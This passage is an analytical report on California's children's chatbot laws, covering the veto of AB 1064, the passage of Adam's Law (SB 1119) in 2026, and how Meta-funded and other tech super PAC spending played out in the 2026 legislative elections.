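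I think the objection about foreseeability is sound, at least based on the bill's wording. The objection about scope is less convincing, because a chatbot had to meet all three parts of the definition, and a company could have offered children a tutor that never asked unprompted questions about their feelings. The law on free speech is unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida rejected a First Amendment argument for dismissing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, but the parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question. CCIA's estimate that the state could lose up to $40 billion a year in tax revenue is not serious, since it assumes that a bill about children's chatbots would cause California to miss nearly all of AI's economic benefits.

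Speaking for Tech Oversight California, Haworth called AB 1064 "the industry's top-priority bill to kill" and blamed a "big-money lobbying campaign" for the veto. The statement did not address Newsom's point about a total ban. Bauer-Kahan accused the governor of siding with the industry over bereaved families, while TechNet thanked him and repeated that the bill had threatened students' access to learning tools.

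### Did the super PAC play a part?

The only connection on record between Meta's super PAC and the veto is timing. Haworth's statement on the day of the veto did not mention super PACs, although the group's next newsletter did. Newsom had also vetoed an AI safety bill before Meta's committee existed. In 2024, he rejected SB 1047, the state's most sweeping such bill up to then, after technology companies objected. Given that history and his staff's existing role in reshaping SB 243, his veto of the stricter bill was not surprising.

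The legislators' votes don't suggest panic either. The Assembly first passed AB 1064 in June 2025 by 59 votes to 12, then gave it final approval in September, with the super PAC in the news, by 60 to 8. Three members switched from no to yes, and two who had voted yes in June did not vote. The Senate had narrowed the bill in between, which probably won over some members, and the roll call doesn't record what members conceded in private beforehand. Still, legislators afraid of Meta's money could easily have withheld their support in September, and few who had backed the bill in June did.

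The lobbying is a more plausible explanation for the veto, since the veto message closely follows the industry's main argument. But the governor may have agreed with that argument without giving in to industry pressure.

### The 2026 bills and Adam's Law

AB 1064 had passed with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the Assembly struck the bill from its file on 22 January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*. By then Common Sense Media had joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), with parental alerts, independent audits and enforcement by the Attorney General. Other child-safety groups objected to a company helping to write its own rules, and the sponsors halted the effort.

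Legislators borrowed its framework for two parallel bills, Padilla's SB 1119 and AB 2023 by Wicks and Bauer-Kahan. Among advocates, Common Sense Media supported both bills, but in April the Children's Advocacy Institute's *SB 1119 and AB 2023* (2026) opposed them as introduced. Industry groups had softened their tone since 2025. CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless amended. The coalition's complaints included costly audits, unclear standards for psychological harm and excessive penalties. TechNet added that SB 243 had barely taken effect and that companies would face two overlapping sets of rules. That July, the committee's list of supporters and opponents included CCIA and TechNet but neither Meta nor Tech Oversight California.

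The three authors eventually put their names on SB 1119, which they called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*), and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

Adam's Law addresses Newsom's objection to AB 1064 by requiring operators that admit children to take "reasonable measures to prevent" harmful behaviour, rather than to offer a chatbot incapable of it, as AB 1064 would have required. Operators must either determine users' ages or give everyone the children's protections. By default, children can use a chatbot for one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications and no memory between conversations. Only a parent can change those settings.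 Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm.

Both sides won changes in the last two months. For the industry, legislators removed punitive damages and replaced yearly audits with one every two years, the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots. They also repealed SB 243's separate rules for minors, addressing part of TechNet's complaint about overlap. Advocates kept the requirement that audits be independent, a year after the industry had got independent audits removed from SB 243. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child", conduct that Meta's guidelines had allowed and the July version of the bill did not ban.

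The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's break reminders and sexual-content rule for minors, but most of the replacements do not apply until 1 July. For those six months, children will have fewer specific protections under California's companion chatbot laws than they had in 2026, although the suicide protocol and the general duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI remain in force.

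## What Meta's money did in the 2026 elections

California held its general election on 3 November 2026, less than eight weeks after Newsom signed Adam's Law. Meta had been setting aside money for it since July 2025, in its own committee and in California Leads, which it funds with Google. Other tech donors ran separate groups. Totals for "tech money" in these races combine all of these groups, and much of the spending came from people with no connection to Meta.

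### The money before the campaign

Meta spent nearly $30 million on California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters, most of it for later use. It put an initial $20 million into its own committee and gave $5 million to California Leads, which also received $5 million from Google and a contribution from the venture capital firm SV Angel. California Leads still had more than $9.5 million in cash at the end of the year, so adding Meta's 2025 total to the committees' 2026 spending would count some of the money twice.

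Meta also spent at least $4.6 million lobbying state officials in 2025, far more than in any other year since it began in 2010. It made 34 "behested payments", gifts to nonprofits at a politician's request, totaling $1,245,000. Newsom was among the politicians who requested them. The payments are small compared with the super PAC, but they connect Meta more directly to Newsom, who vetoed AB 1064. His spokesperson said such gifts do not influence state decisions.

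Meta extended the effort to other states through the American Technology Excellence Project, which it announced in September 2025. In February 2026, AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* attributed the $65 million to that group and the California committee, while the New York Times attributed the same sum to four super PACs. Neither account gives California's share. If it was the $20 million from July 2025, the other $45 million, more than two-thirds of the total, was for the rest of the country.

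The California committee gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond for veterans' and affordable housing, according to the FPPC's list of top donors as updated on 18 November. That is about 3 per cent of the committee's first $20 million. Nguyen had suggested in 2025 that Zuckerberg might use the committee for ballot measures, and this one had little to do with AI. But Airbnb gave the same campaign $1 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave $500,000 each, so the gift looks more like ordinary corporate goodwill than an expression of Zuckerberg's own politics.

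Proposition 40, a one-time tax on the state's billionaires, was a better test of the "personal campaign ATM" charge, because fighting it would have been an obvious way for Zuckerberg to use the company's super PAC for his own interests. A committee whose top donors include Google co-founder Sergey Brin put $158.5 million into the campaign against the measure. The FPPC does not list Meta or its California committee among the opposition's direct donors.

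The FPPC's list covers only committees that formed around a particular candidate or ballot measure and raised at least $1 million, so it doesn't show how much Meta's committee received in total, what it spent on candidates directly, or what it had left. Those figures should be in the itemised reports that committees file with the California Secretary of State.

Annalisa Perea, a Fresno councilmember who won an Assembly seat, had support from "a Meta-funded political action committee", according to a photo caption in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (2026). That phrase could equally describe Meta's own committee or California Leads.

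Some of Meta's money may have reached races through organisations with no obvious link to technology. The FPPC lists Meta as a top donor to an election committee of the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. That committee gave $75,000 to a group supporting David Penaloza in Assembly District 68, and California Leads gave $100,000. A group that raised $2.46 million, mostly from unions, supported his opponent, Jessie Lopez. In District 66, however, the doctors' association and the state teachers' union both gave to a group supporting Sara Deen, $100,000 and $300,000 respectively. The doctors' association chose these candidates, and the FPPC's list doesn't show how much of its money came from Meta.

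### How large the tech money was

Johnson and Kimelman reported that spending on legislative races had passed $128 million by 29 October, compared with nearly $100 million in 2024 and $74.2 million in 2022, the last midterm year. Tech interests, including Meta and Google, supplied at least 20 per cent of the contributions to outside groups active in these races. Half of the ten biggest-spending committees received some tech money.

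*Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (Wolffe, 2026) reported after the election that Silicon Valley companies and investors had spent at least $50 million on the races. Of that, Grow California, funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million, and California Leads spent $17 million. Together the two groups made 30 per cent of all independent expenditures on legislative races.

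That share is higher than Johnson and Kimelman's 20 per cent, but theirs is a minimum and measures the money the groups raised. Unions and business associations also raise money for other purposes, so tech donors can supply a fifth of the contributions and still pay for a larger share of the advertising.

Meta's share of the $17 million is uncertain. California Leads spent about $7.5 million more than it had at the start of the year, so it received more donations in 2026. Wolffe describes its funding as coming mostly from Meta and Google, which could be true even if neither gave anything beyond the original $10 million. Meta therefore contributed at least $5 million, about 4 per cent of the $128 million, not counting what Meta's own committee spent.

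### Assembly District 67

The District 67 race, in parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties, shows how this money worked. In a California primary, the two candidates with the most votes advance to the November election, whatever their party. Ada Briceño, a union leader and former hotel worker, had the endorsement of the state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. Her campaign's polling put her well ahead of the other leading Democrat, Mark Pulido, a Cerritos city councilmember. Then outside groups began spending on Pulido's behalf, and he advanced and she did not.

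Independent expenditures in the race totalled $10 million, about 98 per cent of it in Pulido's favour, according to Crystal Zermeño's CalMatters guest commentary *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California's Legislature* (2026). That was more than triple the spending when the seat was last open. Zermeño, a coordinator for the advocacy group California Common Good, opposes the spending.

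Wolffe's reporting mostly bears this out. She found that interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño or promoting Pulido between 9 April and the primary on 2 June, while two cardrooms, which are local gambling businesses, spent $500,000 to support Briceño. On those numbers, Pulido's share was:

$9.2 million ÷ ($9.2 million + $0.5 million) ≈ 95%

So Zermeño's total is about right, and the percentage may be slightly high. The FPPC's list has no entry for District 67, so it can't be used to resolve the difference.

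Most of the $9.2 million did not come from Meta. By Zermeño's account, Grow California spent $2.6 million supporting Pulido and $1.5 million opposing Briceño, while California Leads and Airbnb each spent $1.2 million supporting Pulido. Airbnb had a local interest because many Anaheim residents object to short-term rentals. California Leads' share was about 13 per cent of the total, and Meta was only one of its donors. Zermeño does not itemize the remaining $2.7 million or so. Part of it came from a group backed by Uber, and some could also have come from Meta.

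Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido "absolutely" owed his place in the November election to the spending. That is plausible, although a losing candidate has reason to think so and campaigns tend to publicise polls that favour them. The outside groups spent about 15 times as much as Pulido's own campaign, which spent $600,000, and few voters follow such a race closely. Pulido won the seat in November, beating Paulo Morales, a Republican.

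### Two verdicts on the primary

Two days after the primary, Bloomberg columnist Erika D. Smith declared the tech industry its clear loser, writing in *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged* (2026) that "Tuesday was a terrible, horrible, no good, very bad night" for tech. The next day, Politico published a story, which Zermeño links to, on why tech had found "rare success" in the state's races below the top offices.

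Smith and Politico can both be right. Smith was writing while officials were still counting votes in some of the most prominent contests, and Politico was writing about the less prominent ones. Calling a success "rare" also implies that there were failures elsewhere. Spending tends to have more effect in a legislative primary, where many voters know little about either candidate before the campaign mail arrives, than in a governor's race that the news covers every day.

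The November results favoured Politico's view, at least for the legislature. Wolffe's CalMatters story was headlined *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (2026). At least nine Democrats with business support won seats. One was Scott Sakakihara, a Union City councilmember, who had $3.41 million in support from tech groups and investors in the primary for Senate District 10, according to a website that tracks tech money. He finished ahead of consumer advocate Anne Kepner and San Jose councilmember David Cohen.

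These wins are weaker evidence that the spending worked than they look. CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026) reported in October that outside groups had concentrated on swing districts and on safe Democratic seats where two Democrats with different politics were competing. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) cited political analysts who said the tech groups mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe seats. Once the preferred Democrat is the only one left in such a district, that candidate is almost certain to win in November. Spending there could affect only the choice between Democrats, and a group that picks strong candidates will win often even if its advertisements change few votes.

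Tech-funded spending did not always succeed. In District 12, north of San Francisco, a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting a Marin County supervisor against Jackie Elward, a progressive councilmember with union support. Elward won, though the FPPC lists just $1.575 million in major donations to the group supporting her. KQED found that tech money became a campaign issue in some races. That could explain why the result was different in District 67, where the spending came late and Briceño had less than two months to make an issue of it. But the districts and candidates also differed, and two races are too few to tell.

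### Did either prediction come true?

Haworth had predicted in Nguyen's article that a technology company would pay to help a legislator's opponent win. The spending in District 67 looked much like that, except that Briceño was not a legislator. Neither were Kepner, Cohen or Elward. None of the four had written an AI bill or voted on SB 243 or AB 1064, so the tech groups can't have been punishing them for doing so.

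These four candidates were more closely tied to labour unions and consumer groups than to AI. Smith writes that Larsen and Brin openly wanted to reduce the unions' influence in the state. That aim explains the choice of a union leader as a target better than chatbot regulation does. The explanation is less certain for California Leads, which has other donors. It also spent its $17 million on other races too, so these examples don't rule out an attack on the author of an AI bill in one of those.

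Haworth also expected that the advertisements would not be about the companies paying for them. Spending figures cannot confirm this, because they show the amount and the candidate but not the message. At least one advertisement was about the tech industry, but it came from a critic of the industry, the advocacy group Tech Equity Action, which drew Zuckerberg, Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Amazon's Jeff Bezos as a mock Mount Rushmore.

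The broader claim, that the money frightens people it is never spent against, is harder to dismiss. Catherine Bracy, founder of TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, told CalMatters months before the primary that legislators "see that war chest" and worry about some future election. District 67 gave them a concrete reason to worry. California Leads strategist Nathan Click told Wolffe that "we aren't taking our foot off the gas for 2028", when the Senate seats that were not on the ballot in 2026 will be up for election. Yet the Assembly passed Adam's Law almost unanimously in the same summer, after the primary had shown what the money could do. OpenAI's support made it easier to vote for, but it was still a strict law on chatbots.

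Meta had said it would support friendly candidates of either party. California Leads backed Republicans, including two sitting legislators, Senator Tony Strickland and Assemblymember Greg Wallis, and a Senate candidate in San Diego, Ed Musgrove. This support was consistent with Meta's promise, although Google also helped pay for it. All three candidates lost in a good year for Democrats, and Click would not discuss the defeats. California Leads succeeded in supporting moderate Democrats against more progressive ones.

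It is unclear whether the winners are friendly to the AI industry. Wolffe calls them moderate and business-backed, but those labels describe where they stand between employers and unions and reveal little about their views on chatbots. There are also only nine of them. In 2025, AB 1064 received 60 votes in the Assembly, where 41 are enough to pass a bill. If all nine had been members then and each had voted no in place of a yes, the bill would still have passed with 51 votes, but that is three short of the 54 needed to override the governor's veto.
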